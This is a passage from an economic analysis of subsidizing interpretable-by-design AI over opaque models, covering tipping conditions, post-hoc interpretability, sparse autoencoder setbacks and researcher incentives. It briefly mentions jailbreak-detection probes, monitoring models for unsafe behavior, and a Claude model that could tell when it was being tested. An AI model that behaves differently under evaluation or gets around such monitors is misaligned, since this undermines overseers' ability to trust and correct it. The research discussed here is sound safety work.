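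The developer has a weaker incentive to do safety work because the work benefits every customer, but the developer negotiates a fee with each one separately and keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose it keeps half the benefit and charges a subscription, and its training data are only partly relevant to customers' tasks (a transferability of 0.5 in the model). If customers also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer does about a quarter as much safety work as would be best for the industry.

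A subsidy to the developer does not necessarily fix this. When the developer does more for safety, customers do correspondingly less, and total safety stays the same until the developer's contribution exceeds what customers would have paid for on their own. Tsoy finds that below that point, a regulator who wants a safer product should subsidize the customers instead. The same could happen with interpretability if a hospital responded to a more readable model by doing fewer checks of its own.

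Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. Interpretable architectures usually perform worse, so customers would have more reason to resist them. In Tsoy's model, the losses also fall on the firm that uses the AI. If a faulty AI model harms people who can't sue and never find out, b is close to zero and the firm has no financial reason to pay for prevention. Fines raise b and liability rules could too, but a firm would pay more for an interpretable model only if being able to read it prevented accidents.

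### Strong and weak substitutes

Use of opaque models may keep growing even after interpretable models take the lead, because use of the old technology stops growing only when ε is at least 1/(1−α). Acemoglu and colleagues call two inputs strong substitutes when ε reaches that level and weak substitutes when it is between 1 and that level.

When two technologies are weak substitutes, progress in the new one ends up benefiting the old one. In AI, better interpretable models might help engineers design chips and write software that make opaque models cheaper to run.

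The paper's equations give the size of the effect. Once interpretable models are well ahead, use of opaque models changes in proportion to

Aᵢ^(1 − (1−α)ε)

where Aᵢ is the productivity of interpretable models. The table shows what happens each time Aᵢ doubles while opaque models stop improving.

| ε | Change in use of opaque models, α = 1/3 | Change in use of opaque models, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
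| 1.2 | +15% | +69% |
| 3 | −50% | +32% |
| 10 | −98% | −50% |

The dividing line between weak and strong substitutes is an ε of 1.5 in the energy calibration, but it rises to 5 if α is 0.8. An ε of 3 would then make interpretable and opaque models weak substitutes. As the earlier formulas showed, a high α makes research cheaper to tip, but it also makes opaque models more likely to remain in wide use afterwards.

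When ε is 3 and α is 0.8, each doubling of Aᵢ doubles the use of interpretable models. It also increases the use of opaque models by 32%, even though their market share shrinks. Whether this matters depends on the harm a funder is worried about. If every opaque model that screens patients or approves loans carries some risk of a hidden fault, total risk rises with the total use of these models, whatever their market share. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that when clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, a temporary research subsidy cannot prevent an environmental disaster and permanent regulation is necessary. The equivalent in AI might be a permanent ban on using opaque models for particular decisions.

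### Interpretable models that explain opaque ones

Some interpretable models would not compete with opaque ones. For example, alongside their weight-sparse transformers, OpenAI researchers built bridges that connect an ordinary dense model to a sparse model trained next to it. Before each attention step and each block of neurons, an encoder translates the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's terms, and a decoder translates it back.

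During training, the team also runs hybrids of the two networks, in which a calculation starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other. They adjust the sparse model until the hybrids give nearly the same output as the dense model alone. If this works, a person can study the sparse model's small circuits in place of the dense model's tangled ones. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and weight-sparse models need so much extra compute that a complete stand-in for a frontier model would be very expensive to build.

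A customer who uses an interpretable model to explain an opaque one needs both. The more people use opaque models, the more there is to explain, so the two are complements and research has no tipping point. If most customers used interpretable models this way, the economic model would have half of all scientists working on each kind in the long run, provided research on both was equally productive.

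Nearly all research goes into opaque models, which suggests that few customers buy the two kinds as a pair. Laboratories and philanthropists pay for much of the work on explaining models, and their budgets need not grow with sales of opaque ones. Firms also show little sign of depending on combinations of models. Fradkin noticed that popular apps used several models and took this as a sign that different models suited different jobs. Demirer and colleagues later added data on firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that most firms with several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one. They think the firms were mostly experimenting with the others.

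Whether users treat interpretable and opaque models as substitutes may depend on the interpretable model's design. A model like Steerling-8B, which lists the topics behind its answers, competes with opaque models for customers, but a weight-sparse model used to study how neural networks work does not. A funder who pays for both as interpretable architectures should count only work on models that compete with opaque ones towards the tipping threshold.

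### If opaque models become readable

Post-hoc interpretability could remove the main reason to pay more for a special architecture, even if it works less well than interpretability by design. Suppose the hospital's interpretable model saves 10% of the clinician's checking time, which lowers the total cost per case from $21 to $20.30. If a post-hoc tool for the opaque model costs ten cents per case and saves 5% of the checking time, the total is $20.10, so the hospital keeps the opaque model.

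A post-hoc explanation tool might not have to be accurate to substitute for an interpretable architecture. Adebayo's experiment showed that post-hoc methods can produce convincing explanations of a scrambled model. If buyers can't tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible, they will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. The market premium for interpretable architectures could then collapse, even though the safety case for them would be as strong as before.

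Progress on post-hoc methods has been uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and teams mapping the same model were getting different results. A pattern that researchers had labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Blopig's *Peering Inside the Black Box* explains a newer technique, which Anthropic released in May 2026. One copy of Claude describes a piece of internal activity in plain English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information, though the two copies might still use words in ways that mislead a human reader.

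In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks were never as tangled as most researchers believed. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped establish the older view while at OpenAI. Cammarata writes that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples, including a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars.

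Cammarata suggests instead that a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result, and not how the neuron developed, might miss the connection and think it had combined unrelated things.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found 1.7% of neurons interpretable in a language model, by its most generous measure. Better tools explain part of the increase, and the new figure depends on how weak a response can be and still count,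 and on how broadly one defines a job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and leaves fuller technical results to a companion paper.

In the experiment most relevant to a subsidy, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, a model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. The retrained model had the same size and training data, but it included newer architectural changes that engineers had developed to help deep networks learn, not to make them interpretable. Cammarata found 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, developers who pursue performance alone have been making their architectures more interpretable as a side effect, and a subsidy may add much less.

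*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes doubtful reactions that MIT Technology Review collected from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

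Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much less than knowing how thousands of neurons together produce a decision. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Labels on neurons may be enough for a customer who wants to know which topics influenced an answer, in which case Steerling-8B would lose much of its advantage. An inspector looking for deception would still need to understand the circuits.

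### A lesson from shale gas

Partial success with post-hoc methods could be a problem for a funder who eventually wants interpretable architectures. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2023), Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous studied a similar problem in energy. Natural gas emits less carbon than coal, so when the US shale boom made gas cheap, power companies burned less coal and emissions fell in the short run. But cheap gas also made clean energy less attractive to inventors. In the model, the boom delays the switch to clean energy and can prevent it permanently.

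The four economists wrote only about energy, so applying their result to AI is an analogy. Opaque models without explanations correspond to coal, opaque models with post-hoc tools to gas, and interpretable-by-design models to renewables. Better post-hoc tools would make today's AI safer, but they would also reduce what customers pay for interpretable architectures, and therefore the reward for research on them. The subsidy would then have to be larger or last longer, even though the architectures had fallen no further behind in performance.

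The analogy with natural gas depends on whether there is a limit to what post-hoc methods can explain. Burning gas always releases carbon, however good the power plant, but nobody has shown that an opaque model must always keep some of its workings hidden. If post-hoc methods can eventually explain everything an inspector needs, abandoning interpretable architectures does no harm. If they never get beyond labels and plausible summaries, they could delay the shift to interpretable architectures for years by satisfying most customers with explanations that miss the faults that matter most.

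In the energy model, the gas boom lowers welfare if governments do nothing, but can raise it if they tax carbon and increase subsidies for clean research. A funder of AI research could likewise support post-hoc tools for the models already in use and increase support for interpretable architectures to offset the demand they lose to those tools. The funder would then be paying for two research programs that partly undercut each other, at least until it became clear how much post-hoc methods could achieve.

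## Whether interpretability research has increasing returns

A temporary subsidy works only if interpretable research continues after it ends. In the 2012 model, research continues partly because each advance makes the next one larger. That assumption looks too strong for interpretable AI. Researchers do build on earlier interpretable designs, but probably less than the model assumes, and they borrow heavily from work on opaque models. Both patterns make tipping less likely, but they also make it cheaper for interpretable models to catch up. Tipping can still happen if users switch readily enough between interpretable and opaque models.

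### Three meanings of increasing returns

An engineer who improves a good training method usually gains more than one who improves a poor method. Equation 11 describes these increasing returns, in which research builds on earlier research. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, distinguishes them from increasing returns across the whole economy because they apply to one line of technology at a time.

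The cost per customer can also fall as more customers use a model. Before training Steerling-8B, Guide Labs built a labeling system called Atlas, which extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into the model's list of named concepts. That work costs the same whether one hospital uses the model or a thousand do. Spreading the cost over more customers doesn't make the next research project more productive.

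Increasing returns can also mean that a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as in Arthur's account of lock-in. This effect can keep customers using opaque models even if nobody does further research.

In the 2012 model, increasing returns come from new research building on earlier research, and both effects of use are left out. Those effects would mostly help opaque models, which have nearly all the users. So a popular tool or a falling price is poor evidence that interpretability research can sustain itself.

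### When research builds on itself less

In Equation 11, the size of an advance is proportional to the productivity of its own research direction. In the extension below, past progress can have a smaller effect, and progress in the rival direction can also contribute. The extension uses the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues but does not appear in their paper.

interpretable advance = γηᵢsᵢ × Aᵢ^ψ × Aₒ^χ

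The own effect, ψ, measures how strongly past interpretable progress raises the size of further interpretable advances. If ψ is 1, doubling interpretable productivity doubles the size of the next advance. If ψ is 0.5, the same doubling makes the next advance 41% larger, and if ψ is 0, it has no effect. The cross effect, χ, measures how strongly past opaque progress raises the size of interpretable advances. The formula for opaque advances is the same, with "interpretable" and "opaque" swapped.

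The extension needs one change to how inventors earn money. In the original model, a successful inventor profits from the whole machine, including the quality that earlier inventors gave it. Under that rule, ψ would affect how fast a direction improves but not where scientists choose to work. In the extension, inventors earn in proportion to the improvement they make. This seems reasonable for AI, where customers can often get last year's quality cheaply from an open-weight model and will pay extra only for improvements. When ψ = 1 and χ = 0, scientists make the same choice under both rules.

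Three effects then decide the relative reward. The price effect contributes the productivity ratio to the power −1, the market size effect contributes it to the power k, and the size of an advance contributes it to the power ψ − χ. Multiplying them, and ignoring research done during the current period, gives

Πᵢ/Πₒ = (ηᵢ/ηₒ) × (Aᵢ/Aₒ)^(k − 1 + ψ − χ)

Research favors the leader when the exponent is positive. Since k is (1−α)(ε−1), the tipping condition is

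(1−α)(ε−1) > 1 − ψ + χ

With ψ at 1 and χ at 0, this is the original requirement that ε exceed 1. With ψ and χ both at 0 and α at 1/3, ε must exceed 2.5. Research can therefore tip even if interpretability researchers never build on one another's work, because a better model still attracts customers, and more customers raise the reward for improving it again. The fourth premise of the case for a subsidy, that interpretability research builds on itself, is stricter than necessary, because enough substitution can make up for weak accumulation.

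At ε = 3 and α = 1/3, research tips for any ψ between 0 and 1, provided χ is less than ψ + 1/3. If α is as high as 0.8, which is plausible for AI, research tips only if ψ exceeds χ by more than 0.6.

### Why weak accumulation makes catching up cheaper

A low ψ slows the leader more than the laggard, because the leader has more past progress and a low ψ makes past progress less useful for new research. If ψ is 0.5 and the gap is 10, the percentage gain from the same research effort is 3.2 times as large for interpretable productivity as for opaque productivity.

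When research is equally likely to succeed in both directions, the gap starts to close once the interpretable share of effort satisfies

sᵢ > 1 / (1 + (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^(1−ψ+χ))

With a gap of 10, ψ at 0.5 and χ at 0, that share is about 24%, whereas the original model requires more than half. The next table sets χ to 0 and α to 1/3. Its last column assumes that opaque productivity would grow by 2% a year if everyone worked on it.

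| ψ | ε must exceed | Share of effort at which a gap of 10 starts to close | Reward multiple needed for a gap of 10, ε = 3 | Years to close a gap of 10 if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 21.5 | 116 |
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 36% | 12.1 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 24% | 6.8 | 69 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 9% | 2.2 | 45 |

Raising χ by 0.5 changes the middle three columns exactly as lowering ψ by 0.5 does.

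Moving 24% of effort to interpretable models only starts to narrow the gap. The laggard's advantage shrinks as the gap does, so a fixed share of effort narrows the gap to a certain point and then holds it there. With ψ at 0.5 and 30% of effort on interpretable models, a gap of 10 narrows only to about 5.4. Reaching parity still takes half of all effort. If the subsidy ended when the gap was 5.4, researchers would go back to opaque models, because the tipping threshold is still at parity.

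A difference in research productivity moves that threshold much further when ψ is low. At ε = 3, if interpretable research were twice as likely to succeed as opaque research, it could sustain itself at a gap of 1.68 with ψ at 1 and at a gap of 8 with ψ at 0. If it were half as likely to succeed, with ψ at 0, interpretable models would have to be 8 times as productive as opaque ones for the research to sustain itself.

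A temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect in one case that resembles lock-in. Suppose ψ is 0, ε is 2.2, and opaque research is 1.6 times as likely to succeed as interpretable research. The tipping condition then fails, so neither direction takes over, and the gap settles at about 10, with 13% of researchers working on interpretable models. A subsidy could narrow the gap while it lasted, but the gap would then return to about 10. Tracking the interpretable share of research over many years would distinguish this case from true lock-in, because the share shrinks under lock-in but holds steady here.

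### How this compares with Acemoglu's own conditions

Acemoglu introduced a similar idea in 2002 and still teaches it. His version has one parameter, δ, which he calls state dependence. It corresponds to ψ = (1+δ)/2 and χ = (1−δ)/2, so the own and cross effects always add up to 1. In his lecture, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the workers who use each technology, which equals 1 + k in the notation used above. The lecture shows that research on both technologies can continue side by side only if σ is less than 1/δ, and that one technology takes over if σ is higher.

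The lecture's condition is harder to meet than the one derived above. At δ = 0.5 and α = 1/3, it requires an ε above 2.5, while the ψ–χ condition requires only 1.75. They differ because the lecture fixes the number of workers on each side, while in the 2012 model workers move to the more productive input and enlarge the market for its inventions. AI seems closer to the 2012 model, since a programmer can switch from one kind of AI model to another in an afternoon.

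In the part of the lecture on energy, Acemoglu sets δ to 1, arguing that better solar panels do little for coal mining. He also warns that δ is hard to measure.

The 2012 paper allows for shared knowledge in a footnote, where it replaces a direction's past productivity with a blend of both directions' productivity. It states that the main results survive if the blend's elasticity of substitution is above 1 once clean technology is far ahead. This means clean researchers must eventually be able to do without new knowledge from the dirty side. The ψ–χ version multiplies the two stocks of knowledge together, so the rival's knowledge always matters. The footnote doesn't cover that case, so researchers need to check how large the cross effect is in AI.

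### Evidence that interpretable designs build on one another

The clearest example is the line of work behind Steerling-8B, in which each step solved a problem that the previous one had exposed. Guide Labs traces this work in its technical report. Concept bottleneck models date from 2020. In 2024, researchers extended the idea to models that generate content. Because no list of named concepts covers everything, they also added a second channel for unnamed concepts, with a training penalty to keep the two channels distinct. Steerling-8B uses both channels and a similar penalty in a language model with 8 billion parameters.

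Guide Labs also published what went wrong in its main training run, which should help whoever trains the next model. Two of the four causes it found, the masking schedule and a shortage of math and code in the data, could have spoiled any diffusion model. The other two, the late overlap between named and unnamed concepts and the lack of steering during pretraining, are specific to interpretable designs. The lack of steering left a late checkpoint hard to steer.

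Post-hoc interpretability has a longer record. Sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work on sparse coding, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying them to models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues also report that understanding has fallen behind capability. This is weak evidence about ψ, because far more people and money go into capability, and a field with a high ψ would still fall behind if its share of the effort were small enough.

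Interpretability researchers share tools as well. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type a sentence and see which of a sparse autoencoder's patterns respond to it. One group's test of whether sparse autoencoders can remove knowledge from a model became part of a public benchmark, SAEBench. OpenAI released its weight-sparse models, their circuits and the code for displaying them.

Shared tools save later researchers time, which can raise η, the chance of success, without raising ψ. A tool that halves the time an experiment takes doubles the field's effective effort only once. For ψ to be high, better tools have to lead to larger discoveries, which in turn lead to better tools, and nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

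### Returns to compute are something else

Guide Labs claims that interpretability improves with scale, which sounds like evidence of increasing returns. The company used curves fitted to its small models to predict four measurements of Steerling-8B. Concepts accounted for 88% of the size of the output scores, against a prediction of 92%. An AI judge rated how well each concept's label matched the words most strongly associated with it, and the average was 3.77 out of 5, against a prediction of 3.87. The error in detecting concepts was almost exactly as predicted. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts was 1.55, against a prediction of 2.19.

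These are good forecasts, but every model in the comparison was trained with roughly the same method. The larger ones did better because they used more compute, without drawing on any later discoveries. Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders have the same limitation, since they describe how a given method improves with scale. Such results matter to a developer deciding how large a model to train, but they can't be used to estimate ψ.

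Automated interpretability is harder to classify. Researchers use AI systems to describe what each neuron or pattern responds to, which would take people far too long. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga reports a 2025 experiment in which this method seemed to work as well on a randomly initialized network as on a trained one. A random network has learned nothing, so the descriptions can't have been worth much. Agarriga blames the descriptions more than the autoencoders and expects both to look better as AI gets better at writing specific descriptions.

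Gao and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck is instead a lack of simple units for automated interpretability to describe, which sparse circuits could supply. If the field needs better AI writers, its progress will come mostly from opaque models and belongs under χ in the economic model. If it needs better units, interpretability researchers have to produce them, and each success would make the next one easier, which is the effect ψ measures.

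### The setback for sparse autoencoders

The best-documented evidence against a high ψ comes from research on sparse autoencoders. Because they are a post-hoc method, this evidence bears only indirectly on interpretable architectures. But they took up much of the field's effort for about two years, so they are a fair test of whether sustained work accumulates.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a task people already cared about, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained two kinds of detector. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's raw internal activity. The other could use only a few of the patterns that a sparse autoencoder had found. The team then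 tested both on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The team expected the sparse detector to generalize better than the linear probe, because it should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data, but it did worse. The linear probe performed very well and took little compute. The sparse detector did help the team find misleading correlations in its data, but removing them also improved the linear probe, and the team thought it could probably have found them by other means.

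Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this experiment and partly because other groups had found similarly disappointing results in probing models, removing knowledge from them and steering them. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

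The age of the winning method matters most for ψ. Probes were already popular by about 2016, yet on this task they beat a newer method that had benefited from years of later research. If each advance had made the next one larger, the newer method should have been well ahead.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. A researcher who judged progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity could therefore report steady improvement while learning little about what the model represents, which would leave later researchers little to build on.

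### What the defenders say

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing, because even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better detector. Marks would rather test interpretability in cases where people have no data that isolates the behavior they are worried about.

Marks's own example is a classifier that uses gender as a shortcut. Marks and coauthors removed the shortcut using patterns found by sparse autoencoders, without any examples labeled by gender. Marks knew of only one other kind of technique that could work under those conditions, concept bottleneck networks, which are interpretable by design. Deleting gendered words from the text, a much simpler method, later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the example weaker evidence but maintains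 that the general argument still holds.

Marks also doubts that interpretability has to be complete to be useful, and argues that if it is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already. If so, a single finding has to explain less to be useful, but this doesn't show that findings accumulate. Marks does concede that when a method that uses no interpretability wins, people should think less of interpretability in general, not only of sparse autoencoders.

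The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, which accompanied one of the parallel negative studies, defends more ambitious research on sparse autoencoders on different grounds. It calls such research reasonable for anyone with a promising direction, but says this is different from believing that the current versions are good.

These replies make the DeepMind result weaker evidence about interpretability as a whole. They do less to support a high ψ, because none of them cites a task on which each new generation of a method brought larger gains than the last.

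*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how DeepMind's team has since gone further, moving away from completely reverse-engineering models and toward work that researchers can check on today's models, using measurable tasks that stand in for safety goals. One example is Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, where adding a direction to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

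Requiring work to prove useful on current models could itself reduce the accumulation of knowledge, because it favors simple methods that produce results quickly. A program that needs ten years of foundational work would fail that test at every stage until the last, even if it would eventually succeed. So the pivot toward such work is evidence of what experienced researchers now expect, but weak evidence of what a longer effort could achieve.

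### Work that has to start again with each model

An interpretability finding is less useful to later researchers if it applies to only one model. For example, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI retuned their circuit search for every combination of model and task, and each retuning took 256 runs. Covering all 20 tasks takes 5,120 runs per model, and researchers still have to read the circuits afterward.

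Much of this is the cost of applying a method, which can fall as computing gets cheaper. That cost matters for ψ only if the results can't be reused. Gao and colleagues hope they can be. They think it plausible that transformers of all sizes, sparse and dense, learn the same basic circuits, so researchers could use a catalogue from small models to decide what to look for in large ones. As preliminary evidence, they found that sparse and dense models do poorly on the same words, with about as close a match as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can do poorly on the same words for different reasons, so this doesn't establish that their circuits match.

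The paper acknowledges that circuits for complex behavior in capable models would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions. On pessimistic assumptions, capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a catalogue of small circuits would be of little use for large models, and ψ would fall as models improved.

Using a fixed list of concepts is a reason to expect a higher ψ for interpretable architectures than for post-hoc methods. Guide Labs uses the same list of named concepts in every model, so a test or correction written for "Risk and Danger" in one model at least has a matching concept in the next. A sparse autoencoder has to rediscover its patterns in each new model, and people then have to relabel them. So far, though, only one company has used a fixed list, and only for one generation of models.

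The evidence as a whole puts ψ above 0 and does not support a value as high as 1, but it hardly narrows the range in between.

### What interpretable models take from opaque ones

The tipping condition uses a single χ, but knowledge can flow more easily one way than the other. Let χ-in measure how much opaque progress adds to interpretable advances, and χ-out how much interpretable progress adds to opaque ones. The condition then splits in two. A growing opaque lead draws researchers away from interpretable models only if

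(1−α)(ε−1) > 1 − ψ + χ-in

and interpretable progress attracts more interpretable research only if

(1−α)(ε−1) > 1 − ψ + χ-out

A high χ-in therefore protects the laggard, while a high χ-out undermines what a subsidy achieves.

Steerling-8B draws heavily on earlier work. Guide Labs took its learning rate, batch size, optimizer and other standard settings unchanged from common practice. It needed its own experiments only for choices without precedent, such as how many unnamed concepts to allow. About 40% of the pretraining text consists of synthetic question-and-answer versions of web documents. To fit curves to its interpretability scores, Guide Labs adapted a formula that other researchers had developed for the loss of opaque models.

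Guide Labs expects the concept module to make up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier-sized model. Nearly everything else is a standard kind of network, so the next interpretable model can use any better method for training such networks.

If an interpretable model is always the best available opaque design plus a module, progress on opaque designs improves both kinds of model, and the gap between them depends mainly on the module. A temporary subsidy that improved the module would narrow the gap, even if it didn't tip research toward interpretable architectures. The gap would stay narrow after the subsidy ended, as long as somebody fitted the module to each new design.

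The drawback is that a constrained copy of an opaque model probably can't perform much better than the original, since anyone can remove the constraint. The tipping result requires interpretable models to catch up with opaque ones and then get slightly ahead. A design of this kind could get ahead only if customers paid for readability itself. Otherwise it would stay just behind the opaque model and depend on it indefinitely.

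### Weight-sparse models inherit less

OpenAI's weight-sparse models also start from familiar parts. They use an architecture like GPT-2's, the widely used AdamW optimizer, and a schedule for gradually removing weights that resembles one from 2017. But standard training needed changes to work well. Sparser models needed higher learning rates, and without them, removing weights gradually brought no benefit. The team also had to stop neurons from losing nearly all their connections. For its largest and sparsest models, it spread the removal of weights over 80% of training instead of the usual 50%.

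The software is further from the mainstream. The standard routine for finding the largest weights after each training step is slow because it sorts them. Gao and colleagues wrote a version that searches for a cutoff instead. In theory it was much faster, but their training system could not make full use of it. They put off fixing this because it would have meant rebuilding their code in a way that slowed down experiments.

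The optimizer also keeps running averages for every weight, including those at zero, so its memory use does not fall as the model gets sparser. Current chips can speed up computation when the zeros follow one regular pattern, but at most twofold. Gao and colleagues believe more research can solve these training problems.

A faster chip or routine for dense networks helps opaque models but does little for weight-sparse ones. Data and basic architecture carry over, which keeps χ-in above zero, but specialized work on weight-sparse models has to build on earlier work of the same kind. A funder would choose between a design that stays close to opaque models by using advances made for them and a weight-sparse design that could in principle build its own lead but starts at least a hundredfold behind in compute.

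If the result of Cammarata's experiment with InceptionV1 carries over to language models, it would also count towards χ-in, because interpretable designs would gain more readable networks from opaque research.

### What flows back to opaque models

OpenAI's work shows that findings can also carry over from sparse models to dense ones. The long-list attack that Gao and colleagues worked out from a sparse circuit also worked on dense models. They then used their bridges to edit a small dense model. In the sparse model, they changed one channel that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second edit, meant to make a line of code ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", had a weaker effect.

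Other interpretability research is about opaque models from the start. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be a useful, low-compute way to monitor frontier models for unsafe behavior. Under Nanda's pragmatic program, researchers judge interpretability by what it can do for current models, nearly all of which are opaque. The more the field focuses on opaque models, the easier they will be to monitor and correct, and so the more attractive to buyers.

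These examples affect the safety and reliability of opaque models, but none made a model better at predicting text. Safety and reliability still count in the economic model, where productivity includes anything that makes a product more valuable to its users. A hospital that could monitor an opaque model cheaply would have less reason to pay for an interpretable one.

In the energy calibration, with α at 1/3, ε at 3 and ψ at 0.5, the leak χ-out would have to exceed 0.83 to prevent tipping. Doubling interpretable productivity would then have to make opaque advances at least 78% larger, and nothing in the evidence suggests an effect of that size. If α is 0.8, the condition for tipping fails at ψ = 0.5 even with no leak. Uncertainty about α, which reflects how AI firms divide their spending between machines and workers, therefore matters more here than uncertainty about χ-out.

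### How to measure ψ and χ

Taking logarithms of the formula for an advance turns it into something that economists could estimate:

log(advance per unit of effort) = constant + ψ log Aᵢ + χ-in log Aₒ

Testing whether interpretability research has increasing returns requires a consistent record of the productivity of interpretable architectures. One candidate measure is the compute an interpretable model needs to reach a fixed loss while passing a fixed test of interpretability. Developers would have to report that figure every year, along with the researcher time and compute they spent improving it. Without the fixed interpretability test, a developer could appear to make progress by letting the model become less interpretable.

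Suppose ten researcher-years raised interpretable productivity by 10%, and interpretable productivity later doubles while opaque productivity stays the same. If ten more researcher-years then raise it by 10% again, ψ is 1. If they raise it by 7%, ψ is about 0.5, and if they raise it by 5%, ψ is 0.

Opaque and interpretable models both improve over time, so a simple time series could not separate ψ from χ-in. A laboratory could separate them by training four models, one for each pairing of an old or new standard network with an old or new concept module. Interpretable models would be benefiting mainly from progress in standard networks if the new network accounted for most of the improvement, and from interpretability research if the new module did. Guide Labs will have most of what it would need for this experiment once it builds a successor to Steerling-8B.

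To estimate χ-out, a laboratory could list the changes to its opaque models that came from interpretability findings and retrain without them. Only the large laboratories could do this, and they rarely publish such details. Counting citations would be an easier way to estimate both flows, but a rough one, since a paper can cite a finding that it doesn't depend on.

Economists have also learned about state dependence from sudden shocks. Acemoglu describes a 2014 study by Hanlon of the British cotton industry during the American Civil War, when supplies of American cotton collapsed. Inventors turned to machinery for Indian cotton, which was relatively abundant but harder to prepare for spinning. The price of Indian cotton then rose relative to other kinds, even though its relative supply had increased. In Acemoglu's model this can happen only if σ + δ is greater than 2, so if σ were 1.6, δ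 would have to be above 0.4.

A comparable shock in AI might be a rule requiring hospitals to use interpretable models. Economists could compare interpretable advances per researcher before and after the rule. If advances per researcher rose as the field gained experience, and opaque models had not improved enough to explain the rise, that would be direct evidence that interpretable research builds on itself.

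## Whether researchers would change direction for money

Researchers are harder to move with money than in the 2012 model, where every scientist switches to interpretable research as soon as it pays slightly more than opaque research. In US medical research, scientists want several times the usual funding to make even a modest change of topic, and they tend to drift back when the money ends. Car makers did redirect their inventions when fuel prices rose, but only gradually. A subsidy for interpretable AI would therefore have to be higher at the start than in the model, and it would probably do more by bringing in new people and companies than by converting established ones.

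### The price of a small change

The most direct evidence comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studies grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists usually propose their own topics, but in a targeted call the NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as pediatric brain tumors. Scientists can ignore the call and apply for ordinary grants, so their choices show how much money it takes to change what they study.

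Myers measured how much a scientist would have to change topic by comparing the text of each funding call with the scientist's earlier publications. Two documents count as similar if both often use the same terms and those terms are rare elsewhere. Across about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, about 1 in 1,800 led to an application. Larger sums also attract more rivals, so Myers adjusted for the predicted number of applicants to each call. If scientists are as likely to apply for a large sum on a distant topic as for a smaller sum on a familiar one, the difference in money measures the cost of changing topic.

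The cost of getting researchers to change direction is high. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early abstract in which a change of one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That is a small change in direction. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be about one standard deviation further away.

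The fourfold figure refers to expected funding. A scientist with a one in four chance of winning would need the prize to be $4 million a year larger to raise their expected funding by $1 million a year.

Money also mattered much less than fit. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers gives several possible reasons. A piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, specialists find it harder to judge ideas outside their field, and scientists care about what they work on and what their colleagues think of it.

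NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fund topics where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have disliked some of those topics for other reasons, which would make switching look more expensive than it is. A grant also pays for staff and equipment, whereas the reward in the 2012 model is profit. So we can't simply multiply the model's required subsidy by four.

### What happened after the grants

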